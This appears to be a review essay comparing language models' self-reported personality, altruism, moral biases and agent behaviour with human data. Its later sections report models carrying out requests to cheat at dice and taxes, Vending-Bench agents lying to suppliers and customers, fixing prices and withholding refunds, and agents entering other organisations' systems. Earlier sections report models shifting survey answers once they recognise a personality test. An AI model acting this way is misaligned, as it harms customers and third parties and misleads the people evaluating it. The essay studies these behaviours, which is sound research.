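Sophie Körner and colleagues at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz gave 70 people and seven chat models questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits, self-esteem and narcissism, and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3, Gemma, Gemini, Phi-3 and Orca 2. On average, the models described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people did, according to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026).

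When the researchers repeated the test a day later, the two sets of Big Five scores correlated at 0.88, about as high as in human samples, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic article *Does Artificial Intelligence Have a Personality?* An earlier study, *Personality testing of large language models*, found limited stability over time, so the consistency may depend on the models or the short interval.

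The people and the models also wrote short descriptions of themselves in German, and ten human raters scored the personality behind each text. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that they rated the models' texts more favourably than the human ones on all five traits, with the largest gap for emotional stability. However, the raters' scores for the human writers correlated at only 0.28 with the writers' own questionnaire answers, so a short text is a poor predictor of how its author would fill in a questionnaire. The raters also recognised whether a person or a model had written a text 83% of the time, so their beliefs about chatbots may have influenced their scores.

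Other researchers have found the same pattern in English-language data. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports the average Big Five Inventory scores of three OpenAI models, each tested 20 times, alongside published human averages.

| Trait (scale of 1 to 5) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
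| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |

GPT-5 scores about 0.85 standard deviations above the human average on agreeableness. If human scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of people rate themselves as more agreeable than GPT-5, and only about 6% would score higher on conscientiousness. GPT-4o and GPT-5 match people on extraversion, which people also generally see as desirable, so the models did not choose the flattering end of every scale.

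### How the number of questions changes the answers

These results seem to conflict with Mei and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 rated itself as less agreeable than the median person. Salecha and colleagues' experiment offers a likely explanation. They gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many questions each prompt contained. Every prompt opened a new session, so the model could not see its answers to earlier prompts. The table shows how GPT-4's scores changed as the number of questions per prompt rose from one to 20.

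| Trait (scale of 1 to 5) | One question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every score moved in the desirable direction. When each prompt contained one question, GPT-4's agreeableness was close to the human average in the previous table, although the two questionnaires differ. Mei and colleagues probably asked their questions one at a time too, since they repeated each one separately.

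Salecha and colleagues argue that the models adjust their answers when the prompt reveals a personality test. After five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, PaLM 2 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers shifted even with only one question in the prompt, about as much as five questions had shifted them. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because a model answering a single question has no other answers to stay consistent with.

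The size of the shift does not depend only on how often a model recognises the survey. Claude 3 recognised it about twice as often as GPT-3.5. Yet when the number of questions rose from one to ten, the smaller Claude 3 model, Haiku, shifted by 0.29 human standard deviations, GPT-3.5 by 0.48, and the larger Claude 3 model, Opus, by 0.62. GPT-4 (1.06) and Llama 3 (0.98) shifted the most.

To check whether the models were simply agreeing with whatever they read, the researchers rewrote the questionnaire so that agreeing with any statement would lower the score. GPT-4 still moved in the desirable direction, but only about half as far (0.54 standard deviations, down from 1.22), so a habit of agreeing may explain part of the shift but not all of it. Paraphrasing the statements made little difference, which counts against the idea that the models were repeating memorised answers to the original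 wording. The paper dates all the experiments to 2023, but some must be later, because the Claude 3 versions it lists are dated 2024.

The one-question scores are not a reliable measure of the model's honest opinion of itself. People normally fill in a whole questionnaire and know what it is, so human averages already include some exaggeration. The long prompt is therefore the closest match to the human procedure, and models look better than people in it. Salecha and colleagues recommend checking self-reports against behaviour.

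### Self-description and choices compared

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, ran such a check on 24 models from nine providers, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4. Each model took an association test, made a series of forced choices and completed a self-report scale.

The association test adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with categories. Models have no comparable reaction time, so Andric asked each model to sort 32 words into "self-interest" and "other-interest". Half the words were positive, such as "generous" and "caring", and half were negative, such as "greedy" and "callous". The score is the share of positive words placed under other-interest, plus the share of negative words placed under self-interest, minus 1. Sorting at random gives 0 and perfect sorting gives 1.

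The models averaged 0.87, and all scored above 0.59. This is weak evidence of altruism because the meanings of the words largely determine the answers. Even a selfish person who knows English will put "selfish" under self-interest. Andric acknowledges that the test measures associations between words, not unconscious attitudes.

For the forced choices, Andric wrote 17 scenarios with two options each, one that favoured the person choosing and one that favoured somebody else. In one, a friend with $100 can keep it all or donate it all. In another, the choice is between resting on a free Saturday and helping a neighbour move. A third offers the choice of anonymously keeping all of $10 or splitting it evenly. In a pilot study with a balanced third option, every model chose that option every time, so the final version left it out. The models had to answer with a single letter. Andric asked each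 question three times and varied the order of the options.

On average, the models chose the option that favoured others 65.6% of the time, ranging from 47.9% for Mistral Nemo to 85.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models' percentages are consistent with 48 answers, not the 51 in the design, so one scenario may have dropped out of the analysis.

The self-report scale had 15 statements about helping others, which the models rated from 1 to 7. One statement describes giving "substantial moral weight" to people who are not in the conversation. Andric converted the mean rating to a percentage by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6. The mean was 5.65, or 77.5%.

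| Pair of measures | Correlation across 24 models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Association test and forced choices | 0.22 | −0.19 to 0.57 |
| Association test and self-report | 0.34 | −0.06 to 0.65 |
| Self-report and forced choices | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.66 |

None of the correlations is statistically significant. But with only 24 models, the intervals include anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one, and Andric warns against concluding that the measures are unrelated.

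His main finding is that the average self-rating exceeded the average rate of altruistic choices by 11.9 percentage points. This "virtue signaling gap", as he calls it, was more than five points for 18 of the 24 models. The direction fits Salecha and colleagues' results, but the size means little because the two percentages measure different things. A self-rating of 5.65 out of 7 converts to 77.5%, but it is not a prediction that the model will choose the altruistic option 77.5% of the time. Only three of the 15 statements were reverse-coded, so a model that answered 7 to everything would score 80%, close to the models' average. The averages therefore cannot show whether the models consider themselves altruistic or just tend to agree with statements.

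### What choices without stakes can show

Andric did not give the scenarios to people, so the only baseline for the 65.6% is the 50% expected by chance. Few people would donate all of their $100, but many would split an anonymous $10 evenly, so the human rate could be well above or below 65.6%. The result therefore cannot show that models are more altruistic than typical humans.

The model also gave up nothing, and Andric told it that it was advising a friend. Advice can be more generous than conduct, as text-davinci-003's advice was in the dictator game. The scoring also rewards some questionable advice. In one scenario a stranger is drowning, and the friend can wait for help or swim out. Telling an untrained swimmer to wait may be the better advice, but it counts as self-interested.

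The forced choices can show which models recommend helping others more often under identical wording, and Andric presents the study mainly as such a comparison. The ranking has some practical interest because users may act on a model's advice. Among the models that both Andric and Affonso tested, however, the ranking did not hold in the cooperation games.

| Model | Andric: choices favouring others | Andric: self-rating | Affonso: cooperation in games |
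|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.9% | 77.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 72.9% | 81.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 64.6% | 88.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.6% | 73.3% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.8% | 68.1% | 56.2% |

GPT-5 Mini ties for the highest rate of altruistic choices in this group but has by far the lowest rate of cooperation. With about 48 answers per model, the differences between the models' choices are too small to mean much, and they are nothing like the gap between the 6.3% and 70.4% cooperation rates in the games. Andric also found no significant difference between providers, whereas Affonso found that the developer was the strongest predictor of cooperation.

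A questionnaire trait can still correspond to behaviour when researchers set it deliberately. Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI’s personality changes the way it interacts with others*, reports that agreeableness promoted cooperation more than any other trait in three models. This shows that models can act out a personality, but it remains unclear whether a model's score predicts its behaviour without such instructions.

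### Altruism and inaction in moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared the answers of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with those of 285 people from a representative US sample. They asked the models either to decide as a person would or to advise a person. Nine of the 22 problems were collective action problems, which set a person's own interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The other 13 were moral dilemmas that set the better overall outcome against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

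In the collective action problems, the models gave more altruistic answers than people. In the moral dilemmas, they had a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for harm that results from doing nothing over harm that results from acting, as when a parent refuses a vaccine with a small risk even though the disease is more dangerous. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* explains that most traditional dilemmas cannot isolate this bias, because the choice that saves the most lives also requires acting. A person who refuses to divert a runaway trolley may be following a rule against killing or may just be reluctant to intervene. Researchers can tell these apart by also using versions in which doing nothing leads to the better outcome.

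The altruism result also depends on whether the altruistic option required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, such as leaving a comfortable situation to help someone. But they chose it 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before, such as staying in a disliked job that helped many people.

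All of the models' extra altruism therefore came from cases where altruism meant doing nothing new. Passivity alone does not fit the numbers either. The table starts from an even split and adds a hypothetical tendency of 25 percentage points towards inaction, altruism, or both.

| Tendency | Altruism requires acting | Altruism requires doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Towards inaction | 25% | 75% |
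| Towards altruism | 75% | 75% |
| Towards both | 50% | 100% |
| Observed in people | about 50% | about 50% |
| Observed in models | about 50% | 99.25% |

A model that was only passive would have chosen the altruistic option less often than people did when it required action. The results look more like a mixture of altruism and passivity. The two cancel out when helping requires action and add up when it doesn't. The 25 points are only an illustration, and the real results are averages over four models and a small number of problems.

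In most of Andric's scenarios, helping others also required action, such as donating money or helping a neighbour move. If his models shared the preference for inaction, the 65.6% may understate how altruistic their answers would have been in balanced scenarios.

### Answers that flip with the wording

In a second study with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The models again showed omission bias, along with a tendency to answer "no" that people did not share. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to do something and when asked whether to refrain from doing it, thus giving opposite recommendations.

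A third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from the same Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. The gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. In this format, "no" can also flatter the writer by telling them they did nothing wrong, but flattery cannot explain the same tendency in the second study's dilemmas, where neither answer flattered anyone.

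To find the origin of both biases, the researchers then compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chat model had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. The Centaur result shows that further training does not always produce the biases. Maier told Dolan that the effort to make the model behave well as a chatbot had caused them.

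This conclusion rests on one family of models. The base model's result is also ambiguous, because a model that answered such questions nearly at random would show no bias. This objection applies less to Centaur, which was trained to predict human choices. Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely" arise from fine-tuning.

### A possible common source

Altruistic answers seem to conflict with a bias towards inaction, because helping people usually means doing something. Post-training could produce both if it rewards the reply least likely to attract criticism.

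People blame someone more for causing harm by acting than for allowing it. So when raters compare two replies to a dilemma in which someone will suffer either way, they may prefer the one that recommends inaction. In a collective action problem, the selfish reply is the easiest to criticise, and raters lose nothing by approving of generosity. A chat model that learned from many such comparisons would recommend generosity when it harms nobody and inaction when every option harms someone. If being generous required disrupting something, these two tendencies would conflict, and the model would choose the generous option less often, as the models in Cheung and colleagues' study did.

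The explanation also fits the sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues measured, since approving of the user's conduct avoids an argument. But the comparison of Llama versions covered the omission and yes–no biases, so it does not show that post-training also caused the altruistic answers. Models could have learned those from idealised text, and post-training may have added only the reluctance to act.

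The reluctance to act also differs between models from the same company. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 answers from GPT-4o and 1,000 from o1-mini, an early reasoning model, to each of two dilemmas about a runaway trolley. The first is whether to pull a lever to divert the trolley, and the second is whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and never recommended pushing the man. o1-mini recommended pulling the lever 99.2% of the time and pushing the man 40.1% of the time, and it refused to answer the footbridge question another 33.1% of the time. Both models are post-trained, so post-training does not always produce a strong preference for inaction.

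## Agents carrying out tasks

In the games, models played for themselves or advised someone else. Companies also use models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps, for example by sending emails, placing orders and setting prices. An agent works for a principal, the person or business that gives the instructions, and its work can affect outsiders such as customers, suppliers and charities. A model that is generous to a partner in a game may still harm these outsiders if its principal wants it to.

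### Carrying out dishonest instructions

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people and models the same job, which few studies of agents do. Most of their experiments used a die-roll task that behavioural scientists have long used to measure cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls that added up to 35, reported each number and earned one cent per point reported. An honest participant therefore earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

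In the first two studies, with 597 and 801 US adults, some participants reported the rolls themselves and others had a simple program report them. The results were almost the same in both studies, although participants in the second could choose whether to delegate and only about half did.

| Method | What the participant did | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
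| Rules | Set the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Example data | Picked one of three sets of sample reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they want to see themselves as honest. A participant who turns a dial towards profit never has to state the lie explicitly. The programs in these two studies could not choose whether to cheat, so the results describe the people who gave the instructions.

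In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans. Another 975 people and GPT-4 then carried out the instructions without knowing whether the writer had addressed a person or a machine. Almost all the agents, human and machine, reported honestly when the writer wanted honesty.

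When the principal wanted a six reported every time, GPT-4 nearly always complied, while many people reported the true rolls instead. The researchers later gave 55 such requests to four models. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of them, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%.

Money cannot explain this gap, because only the people had any to gain. They could earn five cents for each report that matched the principal's wishes, up to 50 cents. Two of the ten rolls were sixes, so a person who reported honestly earned 10 cents if the researchers picked that instruction for payment. An agent could lose 40 cents by refusing to cheat, more than the 25 cents the principal stood to gain from cheating.

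The fourth study used a tax return instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. The Red Cross received 35% of declared income, so any income an agent left undeclared reduced the donation. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, compared with about 95% of full-cheating requests in the die-roll task. Human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks.

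Köbis and colleagues also added warnings to the instructions. In the die-roll task, a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity changed GPT-4's usual answer but not those of the three newer models. All four models mostly refused only when the principal's message ended with a warning that prohibited misreporting the rolls "under any circumstances". In the tax task, milder warnings in the same position were usually enough for every model except Llama.

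Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most altruistic model in Andric's scenarios, still carried out nearly every request to cheat at dice. The simplest explanation is that these models followed their instructions, whether or not that meant being dishonest. Such obedience is not greed, but a person who lies whenever an employer asks is not acting prosocially.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The die appeared on the participants' screens, and Köbis and colleagues note that this version of the task tends to make people more honest than rolling a die in private. The sums were also tiny, and only the researchers lost money from false die reports. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often.

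### A shop that gave away its stock

Real tasks rarely include an explicit request to cheat. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, helped run the experiment and restocked the shelves. The model was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

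The model lost money. Employees talked it into issuing many discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

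Some of these losses were unrelated to generosity. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the model said it would keep the request in mind. It also set prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and for a time told customers to send payment to an account that did not exist.

The discounts are also a poor match for gifts in the dictator game, because the money belonged to the shop's owner. They went to people who asked for them, many of whom were testing how much they could get.

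Anthropic then moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave it better tools and added a second AI agent as its chief executive. According to the follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), discounts fell by about 80% after the executive arrived and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The executive rejected more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it had many of the same weaknesses.

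The shop started to make money, which Anthropic attributes largely to a procedure that made the model check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Better prompts reduced unwise discounts, although by then employees had also grown tired of asking for them. Anthropic says the models made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice", but after a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

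When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters run the same test in their newsroom, the model reportedly set prices to zero several times and gave away stock, according to the AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs*. By then, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Ordinary customers might have asked for fewer favours, and no human shopkeeper served the same people.

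### Shops told to win

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, sets prices and answers complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end. The current version includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance.

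Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Andon Labs, quoted in the business magazine Inc., Opus 4.6 colluded on prices, lied to suppliers about exclusivity, lied to customers about refunds and exploited a rival's desperate situation. Opus 4.6 offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered.

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model running a shop in Anthropic's office also promised refunds it never paid, but the most likely cause there was confusion, not greed. The simulated case looks deliberate because of the reasoning the model wrote down, although such explanations can be misleading.

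Later Claude models behaved differently from one another under the same kind of instruction. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did, and reports finding none of the deception seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 also performed worse on the benchmark. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the deception returned. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

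Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point the model identified price-fixing as a possible breach of US antitrust law, but it later proposed similar arrangements. Across six runs of a version in which several models compete, it refunded customers a total of $8.54.

Models other than Claude have also behaved this way. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to test 20 models from several developers. They told the models to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor forbade misconduct. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that agents told customers that defects were normal product variation, invented company policies to avoid accepting returns, and fixed prices. Three agents formed a cartel, which collapsed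 when one caught another undercutting the agreed price.

The simulation also charged agents for the text they generated, so deliberating over a complaint cost money. Their written reasoning shows that they weighed refund requests carefully at first but later dismissed most of them, often without review. Soltes compares this to the short-sightedness of people under similar pressure. The comparison is plausible, but the Harvard Gazette describes no human participants running the same business. The working paper is still under peer review.

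People in business also bluff about rivals' quotes, and nobody knows how many people would have resisted doing so in a simulation that scored them only on money. Andon Labs designs the test to create incentives for misbehaviour without forcing it, according to notes on a company talk published by AI Engineer (2026). Its results therefore show how models behave under those incentives, which may be very different from how they behave in ordinary work.

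### How an instruction to win changes conduct

In the formula Mei and colleagues fitted to the games, an instruction to maximise a bank balance sets b, the weight on a player's own payoff, to 1 in advance. A $3.50 refund then lowers the score by $3.50, and the score leaves out the customer's loss. Treating customers honestly can still raise the score if it brings them back, but less so as the end of the year approaches.

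Developers also train chat models to follow instructions, so pursuing the assigned goal is a way of helping the principal. The same training can push models towards generosity when a customer asks for a favour. In Project Vend, the customers were real people who kept talking to the model, while the owner's interest in profit appeared in a short set of instructions at the start. Vending-Bench states the goal much more forcefully, and its competitive version adds further pressure. The notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview in *Andon Labs* quote a prompt that threatens the less profitable agents with shutdown.

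The two shops used different models and instructions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the goal. Köbis and colleagues' experiments isolate that effect better, because adding one sentence made the same models refuse requests they had otherwise accepted. But an assigned goal does not fully determine a model's conduct. Opus 4.8 had the same benchmark to win as Opus 4.6, and Andon Labs did not catch it lying.

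A business owner who tells an agent to maximise profit is in much the same position as the participants who turned the dial, because the owner profits from the agent's lies without asking for them. Buyers may even prefer dishonest agents. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent based on its past die reports, participants favoured dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

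### Cooperation with a rival, at the customer's expense

Opus 4.6 was also the most cooperative of the 25 models in Affonso's games, and its cartels are partly consistent with that behaviour, because two sellers who can undercut each other are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two machines sell cans that cost $1 each to 100 customers. If both charge $2.50 and split the customers, each earns $75. If one drops its price to $2 and takes all the customers, it earns $100 and the other earns nothing. If both charge $2, each earns $50.

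Cooperating here means keeping the price high, so customers pay $250 in total instead of $200. A model that reliably returns cooperation would be good at sustaining such an agreement. By contrast, TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. Breaking a promise to keep prices high is dishonest, but it can save customers money. A two-player game cannot show whether a model cares about others or is merely a dependable partner, because there is no third person for the pair to exploit.

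### Incidents and general dispositions

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. These incidents matter a great deal for safety, but they cannot be compared directly with a 71.5% cooperation rate in a game. Researchers record every choice in a game with fixed options, while a disclosure covers only the events somebody noticed. An agent that enters other organisations' systems in one run out of ten is very different from one that does so in one out of 100,000.

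The incidents also have no human baseline. No group of people received the same task, tools and instructions, so it is unknown how many would have done the same. People in that position would also have had to consider the risk of prosecution or of losing their jobs.

A general disposition to act prosocially would have to hold across tasks, goals and partners. One well-documented failure is enough to refute the claim that a model is kind whatever its task, and Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model in the games, failed in this way in Vending-Bench. But such failures cannot show that a model is less prosocial than typical humans, because that requires a comparison with people doing the same job under the same instructions. Among the studies here, only Köbis and colleagues' work includes that comparison, and in it people resisted dishonest orders more often than models did.

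The cases also don't show that a model is selfish, since the profits went to the principal. Project Vend's customers and Köbis and colleagues' principals mostly got what they asked for, at the expense of the shop's owner and the Red Cross. This kind of agreeableness can look like generosity in a game with only two players.

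## Effects of wording, memorised experiments and missing stakes

Most of the evidence that models are generous comes from text-only games. One explanation is that this generosity is an artifact of the tests, caused by their wording, the model's memory of similar experiments or the fact that the model has nothing to lose.

### Twelve small models compared with people

Bin Tareaf built a set of tests called SILICA to measure the effects of wording and memory. Starting in August 2026, he ran twelve open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) 9,115 times on a single consumer graphics card. They played in five environments:

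- a ten-round prisoner's dilemma
- a ten-round public goods game, with and without an option to punish other players
- single rounds of the dictator, ultimatum and trust games
- a game in which each player asks for 11 to 20 points and earns 20 more by asking for exactly one point less than the other player
- a game in which 24 copies of a model meet in random pairs and try to settle on a shared name

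A model counted as matching people only if its average, including the margin of error, fell within a set distance of the published human figure. For dictator gifts, that distance was five percentage points. No model matched people in the dictator game, but this alone does not show that the models were generous, because a model that gave nothing would also fail to match. Only Qwen2.5-14B matched people's ultimatum offers.

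| Player | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: round 1 | Public goods: round 10 | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20–50% | 50% | 15% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 57% | 79% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 40% | 48% | 60% |
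| Qwen1.5-7B | 7% | 50% | 89% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 50% | 99% | 22% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 83% | 53% | 79% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 54% | 78% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 55% | 97% | 47% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 73% | too few runs | too few runs | 20% |

No model cooperated at a human rate in the prisoner's dilemma. Ten cooperated in at least 73% of rounds, and the other two never or almost never did. Some models in the table were also generous in one game but not in another, which a general disposition to be generous would not produce. Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but put its whole endowment into the public good. Gemma 2 always cooperated but offered only 22% in the ultimatum game.

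In the public goods game, where human contributions fall over the rounds, eight of the eleven models with enough data started near the human level, but none ended near it. Contributions rose in seven models, stayed the same in three and fell only in Qwen3-32B, which had begun at 15%. Llama 3.1 was five points above people in the first round and 82 points above them in the tenth, so how generous it looks depends largely on the number of rounds. Part of the difference may arise because the players were copies of one model, and four copies that all contribute half never meet the free riders who discourage human contributors. However, contributions from a simple program that imitates human conditional cooperators did fall in the same game, from 48% to 7%.

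The option to punish free riders usually raises human contributions. It lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine SILICA models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53% of the endowment, and cooperation fell most in the models that spent most on punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found a weaker effect in the same direction. Punishment lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, while it raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20.

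### Changes of wording and order

Bin Tareaf also changed one detail of the experiments at a time. The models' behaviour shifted significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons when the change gave them new content, such as a selfish character to play or labels that described the two options as acting fairly and exploiting. It shifted in 8 of 71 when the change only rearranged the same information, for example by printing the character description as a table.

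Most of this sensitivity is reasonable, because a model that plays a selfish character selfishly is doing what the prompt asks. Sensitivity to details such as the order of the options is harder to justify. Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85% of rounds, but when Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, its rate fell by 58 points, to about 27%. Llama 3.1's rate fell by 40 points, to about 54%. The change in order moved Qwen3-14B from far more cooperative than people to within the human range.

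Qwen3-8B's cooperation fell by 99 points when it was asked to reason step by step before choosing. Li and Shirado produced a similar but smaller drop in GPT-4o. Larger models may be steadier, since GPT-4's choices were robust to reordering the options in Akata and colleagues' games.

The order of a list can also mislead researchers about why models behave as they do. In the naming game, five models agreed in all of the first twenty meetings, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf first concluded that the models were recalling a known result, not negotiating. He then gave each copy the names in a different order. The models still settled on a shared name, but took 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50.

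In the dictator game, models' tendency to split evenly is fairly robust to rewording. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight models ten neutral wordings of the request and repeated each ten times. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the developer's standing instruction, placed before the user's message). Most models centred on an even split despite these changes, and when they departed from it, they tended to give away more than half. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception and kept more for itself.

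DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split. Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic, giving far more when the prompt used "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin" for the currency. It also gave a larger share as the sum grew, whereas people give a smaller share. Short system prompts had little effect on most models, but the long ones written for DeepSeek's and xAI's own assistants made Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini more generous. A model may therefore be more or less generous in a product than in an experiment without a system prompt.

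People respond to wording too. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions and found that dictators leave the other player more when they are asked to take money than when they are asked to give it. The human average of 28% therefore also depends on how the game is described. Unlike a change in the order of two labels, though, a change from giving to taking at least alters what the player seems to be doing.

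Differences between models may be more stable across prompts than any one model's score. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reports that models facing a social dilemma divided into an egoistic type and an altruistic type, and that this division held under every prompt variation tested.

### Memorised experiments

Economists have written about these games for decades, so a model's training text probably contains the games' rules, theory and usual results. A model that recognises the ultimatum game could repeat what people usually do and ignore the payoffs in the prompt. Bin Tareaf tested for this by changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer was no longer profitable.

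In his altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants the most points should therefore reject an offer of 30 out of 100.

However, a model could reject an offer of 30 either by calculating the payoffs or by copying remembered human behaviour, since people often reject offers below about a third of the money. Offers between 30 and 40, such as 33 or 37, distinguish the two, because people usually accept them even though the payoffs favour rejection.

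Models that play copies of themselves seldom see such offers, and in the original design seven of nine never saw one. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, and ran twenty games at each. The table shows how three models responded when the payoff for rejection was 40 points.

| Offer | Choice that earns more | Human habit | R1-Distill | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
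|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 30 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 33 | Reject | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 37 | Reject | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 45 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Only R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason like DeepSeek's R1, switched from rejecting to accepting at 40. Qwen3-32B shows the clearest sign of a memorised threshold. It had no threshold in the ordinary game, but when the payoffs changed it adopted the human one, and so lost 7 points at an offer of 33 and 3 points at 37. Two other models moved their thresholds partway towards 40, and two lowered theirs although the new payoffs favoured a higher one.

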